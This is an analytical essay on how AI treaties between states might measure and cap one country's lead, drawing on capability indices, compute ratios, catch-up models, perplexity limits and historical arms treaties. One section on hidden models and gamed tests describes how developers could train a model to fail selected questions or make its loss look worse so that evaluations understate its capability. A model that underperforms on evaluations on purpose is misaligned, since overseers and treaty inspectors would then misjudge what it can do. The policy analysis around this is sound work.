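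The index also has no natural zero, so a 2:1 limit on scores would be meaningless. A score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100, and adding 1,000 to every score would bring all the ratios close to 1 without changing the gaps. Negotiators could instead cap the gap, measured in points or converted to months.

Measurement error is large compared with the leads being measured. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That is almost 7 points, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. The timing of releases adds more noise. Suppose a treaty allows a gap of 7 points, and the leading state's developers release a model that puts them 9 points ahead. A week later, the other state's developers release one that narrows the gap to 5 points. If the treaty's restrictions depended on the latest releases, they would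 take effect and lapse within a week.

### Economic and military results

Governments ultimately care about what AI does for their wealth and their armed forces. Economists could track the first with a ratio of national output. If two economies start with ratio R₀ and grow at yearly rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio after t years is

R₀ × ((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))ᵗ.

An economy growing at 10% a year would double its size relative to one growing at 4% in about twelve years. At 30%, it would take about three years. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that relative economic size is a weak warning sign, because the AI responsible may be years old by the time the ratio has moved enough to prove that one side is pulling away. Economists would also have to work out how much of the growth came from AI.

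Measuring results can even change which country appears to lead. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about spreading AI through the economy. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But American companies earn far more direct revenue from their models and lead in self-driving cars. A treaty based on frontier models would restrain the United States, but it could restrain China instead if it were based on adoption.

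Military results are the most direct measure of dominance but the hardest to observe. A sensible test between nuclear powers would be whether each could still retaliate after a surprise attack, since Fearon's doubts about AI dominance rest on that ability. But a state that learned how to find its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret, and the rival would not let inspectors examine its submarine force to check whether it was still hidden. Conventional strength is easier to observe, though counting drones or missiles would miss an advantage in planning or cyberattacks.

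### Why a fivefold lead in compute can mean a lag of months

AI Futures Project estimates that China will be three to six months behind through 2028, with a fivefold disadvantage in compute. Chan's April 2026 estimate is less precise, at "several months or more". Both gaps are much smaller than the difference in compute might suggest.

When a quantity grows exponentially, a ratio corresponds to a fixed delay, equal to the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a state with a fifth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 14 months ago. A state's total compute also matters less than the compute of its largest single project. At that growth rate, a ratio of 1.5:1 to 2:1 between the leading projects corresponds to a delay of 3.5 to 6 months, which happens to match the lag in AI Futures Project's scenario.

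Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so five times the compute yields about 2.2 times the pace. Chinese companies have also worked hard to get more from fewer chips. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and number formats that save memory by storing values less precisely.

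Discoveries also leak to rivals through published papers, the hiring of each other's staff, espionage and conversations with each other's models. Rivals can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, and several American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing so on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation helps only up to a point and credits Chinese researchers with innovations of their own. AI Futures Project treats leaks in general as the reason all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

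Leaks matter most to a treaty because their effect depends on the size of the gap. The further behind a follower is, the more it has to copy. Even if the leader's research is faster, its lead can therefore level off once the follower copies enough each month to make up for its own slower research.

### From lag to catch-up time

Gan turns this into a formula. The capability gap, G, is the distance between the two sides' best models on some scale. The follower's own research moves it forward by a points a month. It also learns from the leader, closing a fraction d of the remaining gap each month. Its speed is therefore a + dG. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed, and after t months it is

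G(t) = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d,

where G on the right is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting G(t) to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a).

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, it was advancing at speed a + dG, so its calendar lag was G / (a + dG) months. Catching up after the halt takes longer than that because the follower slows down as it has less left to copy.

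If the gap is 100 points, with a = 3.4 and d = 0.132, the follower starts at 3.4 + 13.2 = 16.6 points a month, which puts it six months behind at that rate. But the follower slows as the gap narrows, so after six months it has covered only 69 points, and it needs another six months to cover the remaining 31.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from the leader's discoveries |
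|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 13 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

A six-month lag would take six months to close without any leaks. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer catching up takes. If a follower needs 12 months to catch up, Gan's formula implies that it gets 58% of its progress from the leader when it starts eight months behind, 80% when it starts six months behind, and 94% when it starts four months behind. In a fuller version of the model, where compute keeps growing and AI speeds up research, the share for a six-month lag is 81%.

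Gan calculates these percentages rather than measuring them, taking the lag and the 12 months from a scenario by AI Futures Project and working backwards to the leaks that would produce them. Twelve months may be too long for a fivefold gap in compute. The fuller version implies that the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, but under Gan's own assumption about diminishing returns, a fifth of the compute should give about 45%. Putting 45% into the simple formula gives a catch-up time of almost nine months. A follower would take the full 12 only if it were also weak in other ways, such as talent or data.

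The difference matters because two followers with the same lag can pose very different threats. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A treaty that limited only the lag would treat the two cases alike. Catch-up time is the better measure for a leader worried about halting, though inspectors would have to estimate a and d, which nobody can observe directly.

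The same model can be used to estimate how much a limit on the gap would slow the leader. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. To bring the gap in the example down from 100 points to 50 and keep it there, the leader would have to slow from 16.6 points a month to 10, a cut of 40%. If it then tightened security and halved the rate of leaks, the gap would drift back up to 100 even though the leader had kept to its new speed. Under a limit on the gap, a government's rules on espionage, publication and the hiring of foreign researchers would therefore all be a legitimate concern of the other side.

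### Hidden models, gamed tests and secret methods

Public scores leave out models that developers have not released. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's data, notes that the company's own figures for November 2026 include an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2.

A relative limit would also give both sides a reason to score low on capability tests. AI companies now want high scores because they attract customers and investors. Under a limit, the leader would want its own scores to be low and its rival's to be high, so that the gap looked small. Its developers could train a model to fail selected questions or test it without the software tools that make it most useful. The leader would also have no reason to complain if a follower inflated its scores by training on the test questions. The follower, however, would want to look weak,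 because a larger measured gap would force the leader to slow down or share more.

Testing is getting harder even when developers are honest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Those abilities drive the feedback loop that makes a lead dangerous.

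Input measures can miss an advantage that comes from secret methods, because a count of chips does not capture better algorithms. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the world's AI progress comes from better software. Inspectors could make the same estimate for each state, but only if they knew how much compute its training runs used.

Giving outsiders full access might not solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an independent inspection with access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The problem would be more serious between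 rival governments. A government would have to accept a similar verdict about its own security without seeing the evidence, and an inspector who revealed the evidence might help that government catch up.

### Limits by perplexity

One measure attracted particular attention in late 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually occur, its loss is

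L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.69. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

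OpenAI's leaders followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed the two principles as a fancy way of having no limits.

A "relative" limit here concerns one state getting too far ahead of another, whereas OpenAI's concern is AI getting too far ahead of humans. A common limit on perplexity would be an absolute limit for states, though it could still narrow the gap between them as a side effect. If the leader reached the limit first and waited there, a follower six months behind would catch up in about 12 months on Gan's assumptions. If the leader met the safety conditions sooner, it could move past the limit with part of its lead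 intact.

Perplexity would have one advantage over ordinary tests, which is that it has no fixed set of questions to run out of. But it is hard to compare across developers. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If a model's total loss on a word is 2, its loss per token is 2 when the word is one token and 1 when it is two. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. The parties would still need to agree on a text, in languages fair to both, that neither had used in training.

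OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures are measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. A gap of 0.02 between two states would therefore mean a lag of 11 months at the old rate but a month and a half at the new one. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

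Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If scores rose by 14 points a year, that 22-point difference would be about 19 months of progress.

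*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, describes how GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that developers could adjust training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He would track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

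Kaplan's objections have even more force between states, because a state that games a treaty might gain a lasting military advantage, while a company that games a voluntary limit risks its reputation. Two states could report identical losses for their models even if reinforcement learning had put one far ahead. Of his alternative measures, the speed-up of AI research is the most relevant to dominance because it affects whether a lead will grow, but METR could not publish most of its evidence on this speed-up.

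### What a legal definition would need

The choice of measure largely decides who is in breach on the first day. Here are four simple rules, applied to the figures above.

| Possible rule | Present position | Is the United States over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| No state has more than half of the world's AI compute | 75% | Yes |
| No state has more than twice another's compute per person | 20 times China's | Yes, by a wide margin |
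| No state's largest project has more than twice the compute of another's | 1.5 to 2 times China's, in a forecast | No, but close |
| No state is more than a year ahead | Three to six months ahead of China, in a forecast | No |

American negotiators would presumably prefer the last rule and Chinese negotiators the first. Neither preference is evidence of which rule best predicts domination, and there is no historical case to test the rules against.

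Work on a narrower problem offers some guidance. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out three conditions for a law limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable: restricting the activity should slow progress, companies should not be able to escape by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research and for giving outsiders access.

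To meet the second condition, a definition of dominance needs strict rules about ownership. Chan lists overseas compute among the ways that Chinese laboratories keep up, so a treaty would have to specify whether a rented chip counts for the state where it is located, the state whose company owns it or the state whose company uses it. Counting it for both the owner's state and the user's state would be crude, but neither could then leave it out of its total. The definition would also have to cover the best model that exists, whether or not it has been released, and specify the conditions for testing it.

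Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability work than too little. That makes sense for a company, which loses some compute if the classification is wrong. Between states, a false finding of dominance could set off sanctions or an attack, so the treaty would need a margin for error. A six-month limit could be almost impossible to apply fairly when a single score is uncertain by almost 7 points. An 18-month limit would be easier to apply, but it might allow a decisive lead if AI research sped up sharply.

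An agreement could measure dominance in two stages. The first would use an easily counted input that both sides could check, such as a share of compute, to trigger closer inspection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s used warship tonnage as a similarly countable measure, but set limits on it directly. In the second stage, inspectors would examine capabilities and the speed of research before anyone declared a breach. This would leave room for judgement, but also for arguments about who does the judging. The parties would also need to set a date for revising the thresholds, because a figure based on one year's pace of progress could be obsolete by the next.

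Finally, the definition would have to specify whether a temporary lead counts. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower does not achieve dominance if that means building such AI first, but it could have done so long before the leader restarted if a lead of a few months would be enough to disable a rival's defences.

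## Arms treaties that fixed relative strength

No treaty fixes states' relative strength in AI, but several have fixed it in warships, missiles and tanks. The negotiators of each treaty had to choose what to count and how much to allow each party, and their rules differed considerably.

| Rule | Agreement | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan |
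| Negotiated equivalence | Argentina and Chile, 1902 | Fleets of roughly equal value, with the details left to later talks |
| Equal ceilings | New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia |
| Maximum share | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | About a third of all permitted tanks for any one state |
| Ratio tied to population | Florence agreement, 1996 | Heavy weapons of 5:2:2 for Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia |

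### A fixed ratio at sea

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a race to build battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships. The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), stopped the race. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The treaty applied the same 5:5:3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan to aircraft carriers, allowing the first two 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000.

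A tonnage ratio alone would have let a navy concentrate its allowance in a few ships more powerful than any rival's. The treaty therefore also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. At that size, the tonnage allowances were enough for 15 ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years, and after that only to replace one that was about 20 years old. The ratio would take full effect only as navies retired old ships, so at first Britain could keep 580,450 tons and the United States 500,650. The three largest navies gave up 70 ships they had built, started or planned.

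Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of American strength, which they considered the minimum for winning a war, but the agreed ratio was 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted the lower figure because he expected Japan to lose an open race against American industry. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, saw the same disadvantage as a reason for Japan to arm as fully as it could.

Article XIX made the 60% ratio easier for Japan to accept. It banned new fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands, including the American Philippines, British Hong Kong and Japanese Formosa. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies west of the area where Britain was restricted. If the American fleet lost a third of its fighting strength on a long crossing with no major base at the far end, Japan's three ships to America's five would be like nine to ten. The clause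 brought Japan close to parity in its own waters, but it left the Philippines and Hong Kong hard to defend. This was a bargain over power itself, of the kind Chadefaux describes, because the stronger states gave up some of the means of using their strength.

Competition moved to ships that the ratio did not cover. The treaty limited most other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies soon treated these limits as the standard design for a cruiser. Negotiators also failed to agree on a limit for total submarine tonnage. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, while France wanted 90,000 tons of them.

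In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva, without France and Italy, to extend the limits, but they failed to agree. The American delegates wanted large, long-range cruisers because their navy had few bases abroad. The British wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them smaller, to guard trade routes. A limit of 300,000 tons would allow 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 50 of 6,000, so even equal tonnage would have suited one navy better than the other.

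A conference in London closed most of the gap in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* postponed the building of replacement capital ships until after 1936. It also limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan's limits were 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100% in submarines.

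That was close to the 70% that Japan's planners had asked for, but the treaty split the Japanese navy. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, resigned in protest. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. The treaty's opponents then drove many of its supporters out of senior naval posts. In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a common upper limit, which would have entitled it to parity. Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and that treaty expired on 31 December 1936.

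The parties had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship, how large it was and when they finished it, but they had no right to inspect. Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and France started more battleship tonnage in 1935–36 than the treaty allowed. The system survived these violations, but ended because Japan no longer accepted a smaller share and used its right to leave. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed in 1936, limited the size of individual ships and provided for the exchange of information on construction, but it no longer fixed a ratio between the fleets because it set no total tonnages.

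### Equivalence between Argentina and Chile

Two decades before the Washington treaty, Argentina and Chile tried a much vaguer rule. Their fleets reached parity in 1898, and the Argentine president warned that he would buy two warships for every one that Chile added (Garay, 2012, *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*). The race nearly bankrupted both states. In 1902 the British banks Baring and Rothschild pressed their government to stop the purchases, and Britain helped the two sides reach a settlement.

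The text, in the Chilean collection *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*, contains no tonnages. The two governments gave up the warships they had under construction. They promised to reduce their fleets within a year to a "discreta equivalencia", roughly a prudent equivalence, and to keep negotiating until they agreed what that meant. If they could not agree, the British government would decide as arbitrator. For five years, neither could add to its navy without giving the other 18 months' notice, which gave the other time to order ships too. The pact did not cover coastal fortifications or vessels meant only for defending ports, a category that included submarines.

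The vagueness helped the pact pass two suspicious parliaments. In July 1902 the governments added that neither had to sell ships to reach equivalence, since it could disarm some instead. Each would keep the fleet it needed, Chile in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic and the River Plate. Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved the naval convention by 53 votes to 13, and Argentina's approved the pacts by 62 to 5. The *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile* (1903) then set out how the two governments would carry out the reductions.

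Garay argues that the outcome was not really equal, because the pact confirmed Argentine superiority at sea in return for Argentina's recognition of the Pacific as Chile's sphere of influence. Both sides still carried out the pact, and Argentina sold two armoured ships, the *Rivadavia* and the *Moreno*.

Brazil, which was not bound by the naval limits between Argentina and Chile, upset them by ordering three battleships in 1904. Argentina's president later declared that no sacrifice was too great to stop another South American country from overtaking it at sea. In 1908 the Argentine Congress renounced the limits to rearm against Brazil, although the five-year freeze was due to expire at about that time anyway. Chile ordered new battleships in 1910, and later proposals to limit all three navies failed. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness, but it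 would be less serious for now because no other state has anywhere near as much compute.

### Equal ceilings for nuclear forces

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union led to unequal limits. In 1972, SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at roughly the existing level, which left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The United States could accept this partly because the agreement did not count bombers or warheads, in which it was ahead. SALT II (1979) set an equal total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely kept to it until 1986.

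Counting launchers missed the most important change of the period, the introduction of missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each at a different target. When the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three each, it gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. SALT II set a separate ceiling on missiles with multiple warheads, but by then both sides had deployed hundreds of them.

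New START (2010) counted warheads as well. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage. The two sides exchanged data and watched each other by satellite, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

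Both sides met New START's ceilings by the 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It promised to stay within the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer check this on the ground. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

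Equal ceilings are easier to defend at home than a 5:5:3 ratio, since neither government has to explain why its limit is lower. But they suit states that are already roughly equal, and the United States and China do not have roughly equal compute. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, questions the assumption that arms control has to preserve parity and symmetry. New START also had the same weakness as the Argentine pact, since its limits did not cover China, which was expanding its arsenal.

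### A maximum share in Europe

NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances, such as 20,000 tanks each, in the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. Under Article VI, the sufficiency rule, no single state could have more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit.

| Weapon | Both alliances | Most for one state | Share |
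|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery pieces | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

In practice the one-third rule restrained only the Soviet Union, because no other state in the area had enough weapons to exceed it. The limit was a third of the permitted total, not a third of what states actually had. This difference would matter a lot for AI. The United States has about 75 of every 100 units of advanced compute. If a treaty permitted 100 units worldwide, a one-third rule would leave the United States with 33. If the rule used actual stocks, the United States would have to drop to 12.5 units, because the other countries' 25 units would have to make up two-thirds of the total.

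Limiting each state's weapons does not stop two states from combining theirs. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe dealt with this by setting a ceiling for each alliance, until the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and many of its members later joined NATO. A 1999 revision would have replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO's members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it too.

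While the treaty was working, its parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors checked the reductions on site. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits it with stabilising East–West competition and making the security environment more predictable. But the treaty did not cover naval forces or anything east of the Urals, and the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons there before signing.

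### A ratio tied to population

The former enemies in the Bosnian War made an agreement modeled on the CFE Treaty, and it has outlasted that treaty. The *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, part of the 1995 Dayton peace settlement, gave them 180 days to negotiate ceilings on the same five types of weapon. If they failed, default limits would apply in a ratio of 5:2:2, based roughly on population. Yugoslavia, then Serbia and Montenegro, would be limited to 75% of its existing weapons, and Croatia and Bosnia would each be limited to 30% of Yugoslavia's existing stock. Bosnia's allowance would be divided 2:1 between the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska.

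Limits would apply by default if the parties failed to agree, so no party could escape them by stalling. The agreement they signed in Florence in June 1996 kept to the 5:2:2 ratio, with 1,025 tanks for Yugoslavia and 410 each for Croatia and Bosnia.

Allowing equal weapons per person, though seemingly fair, let Yugoslavia have five weapons for every four held by Croatia and Bosnia combined. The imbalance was greater between the likely sides in a new war. Yugoslavia and the Republika Srpska together would have 85% of the Yugoslav baseline, while Croatia and the Federation would have 50%, a ratio of 1.7:1. A population rule for compute would put China ahead of the United States.

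The agreement has a good record, according to *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* (Djokic, 2025). The parties finished their reductions by November 1997, and all have stayed well below the limits since. The OSCE, the European security organisation that oversaw the talks, noted early on that the parties had destroyed somewhat more weapons than required.

Each party reports its forces and the locations of its weapons every year. The others can inspect 15% of the declared units and storage sites, and they need not say which ones until their inspectors arrive. The host cannot refuse an inspection of a declared site, though it can refuse one elsewhere. Inspectors made at least 817 such visits between 1997 and 2023.

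Djokic attributes this record to a very detailed text, outside arbiters in the tense early years, and a small group of officers and diplomats who know each other well. The only interruption came in 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. She also warns that low military budgets might explain the small stocks just as well, and that it is very hard to tell how much the agreement contributed to peace. States can easily keep to a limit far above what they want to own. Such a limit also does little to fix the actual ratio, which can change as long as everyone stays below the maximum.

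The agreement leaves out most police weapons, and some police forces in Bosnia have been buying armoured vehicles. Its parties disagree on whether armed drones count as combat aircraft. Serbia already has such drones, and Croatia ordered some in late 2024.

### Why such treaties are rare

Arms races are expensive and often leave both sides about where they started, so limits should appeal to everyone, yet states seldom agree on them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections can reveal too much. To confirm that a base contains no banned weapons, inspectors have to look around it, and what they see may help their own government attack it. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove this fear by letting in enough inspectors. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency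 to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

Their model makes the transparency requirement exact. In each period, a cheating state pays k to build weapons in secret and succeeds with probability p. If it has not succeeded yet, the other side catches it with probability q. Let S be what the agreement saves the two sides together, and G what the cheat gains from being armed rather than facing punishment. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating only if

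[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheat would lose it. Suppose S = 4, G = 15 and k = 0.2. The chance of detection must be at least 25% if p is 10%, and at least 62.5% if the weapon is quicker to make and p is 20%. If the inspected state can safely reveal only enough for a 40% chance of detection, the two states can limit the weapon that is slower to make but not the quicker one.

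The naval treaties fit this account well. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could reveal enough without inspectors. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, because conscripts could quickly fill out an army and factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped believing in the British guarantee against a German attack.

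During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman credit them with the success of SALT I, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Mobile missiles could evade satellites, so the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections in its own factories. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

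No such compromise emerged in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspections could have revealed ways to do it. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

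The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the tradeoff did not necessarily cause all of it. Some earlier scholars considered domestic politics the bigger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians object mostly because adequate inspections would be so intrusive. Japan does not fit that explanation well, because its rivals could easily count its battleships and domestic opposition still ended the treaty. The tradeoff seems to explain which limits states can agree on better than it explains how long those limits last.

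### What carries over to AI

Advanced AI chips can be counted, few companies can make them, and most sit in large data centres that are hard to hide. Few parties would need to agree, since the United States and China have most of these chips. An AI treaty could set a ratio between states' total compute and limit the compute used in any single training run, much as the Washington treaty set a ratio between fleets' total tonnage and limited the size of each ship.

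AI is harder to limit than battleships were because it also has civilian uses. A government that scrapped a battleship saved money, and legislators and bankers supported naval limits in large part because the ships were expensive. A government that gave up AI chips would also lose their civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for arms control, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. In this respect AI is more like the aircraft of the 1920s, which the great powers failed to limit.

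AI also changes much faster than warships did. The Washington treaty was based on capital ships serving for about 20 years, and it scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight. If compute kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow more than 65,000-fold in eight years. A fixed ratio between states could survive that growth, but a fixed limit on the amount of compute would be obsolete long before then.

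Better algorithms would affect a cap on chips much as multiple warheads affected the cap on launchers, by increasing what each counted unit can do. But fitting new warheads took years, and each side could watch the other's test flights. A state could install a better algorithm on all its chips within days, and the change would not be detectable by satellite.

Inspecting algorithms would make the tradeoff between transparency and security unusually severe, because an inspector who learns how a rival trains its models may bring the method home. Counting battleships doesn't transfer capability in this way. Counting chips reveals much less than inspecting algorithms, so hardware limits would be the safest to verify, but they would also be the easiest to undermine through secret progress in software.

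## What draft agreements would cap

Researchers have written two detailed proposals for an AI agreement led by the United States and China: a draft treaty in 2025 and a year-by-year scenario in 2026. Both are mainly meant to keep humans from losing control of AI. They aren't intended to fix the relative strength of states, but they would change it. The draft treaty would stop the leader from training larger models, and the scenario would let other countries catch up.

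### One ceiling for every training run

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same limits for every party. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the paper's figures.

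| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban starts well below the amount of computation that leading developers already use to train models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the ban. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week at full speed to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

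Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to cap training compute, measured in FLOP, because it can be estimated before training, when nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities.

They list the loss of the American technological lead among the draft's costs. The United States would keep a lead at first, however, because people could go on using existing models, and a country whose best model was worse could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a better one. A state with more chips could also still run more copies of its models. The United States would mainly lose the ability to extend its lead by using more chips for larger training runs. The gap between existing models would close only if developers shared them, spies stole them, or newer models trained under the cap eventually matched them.

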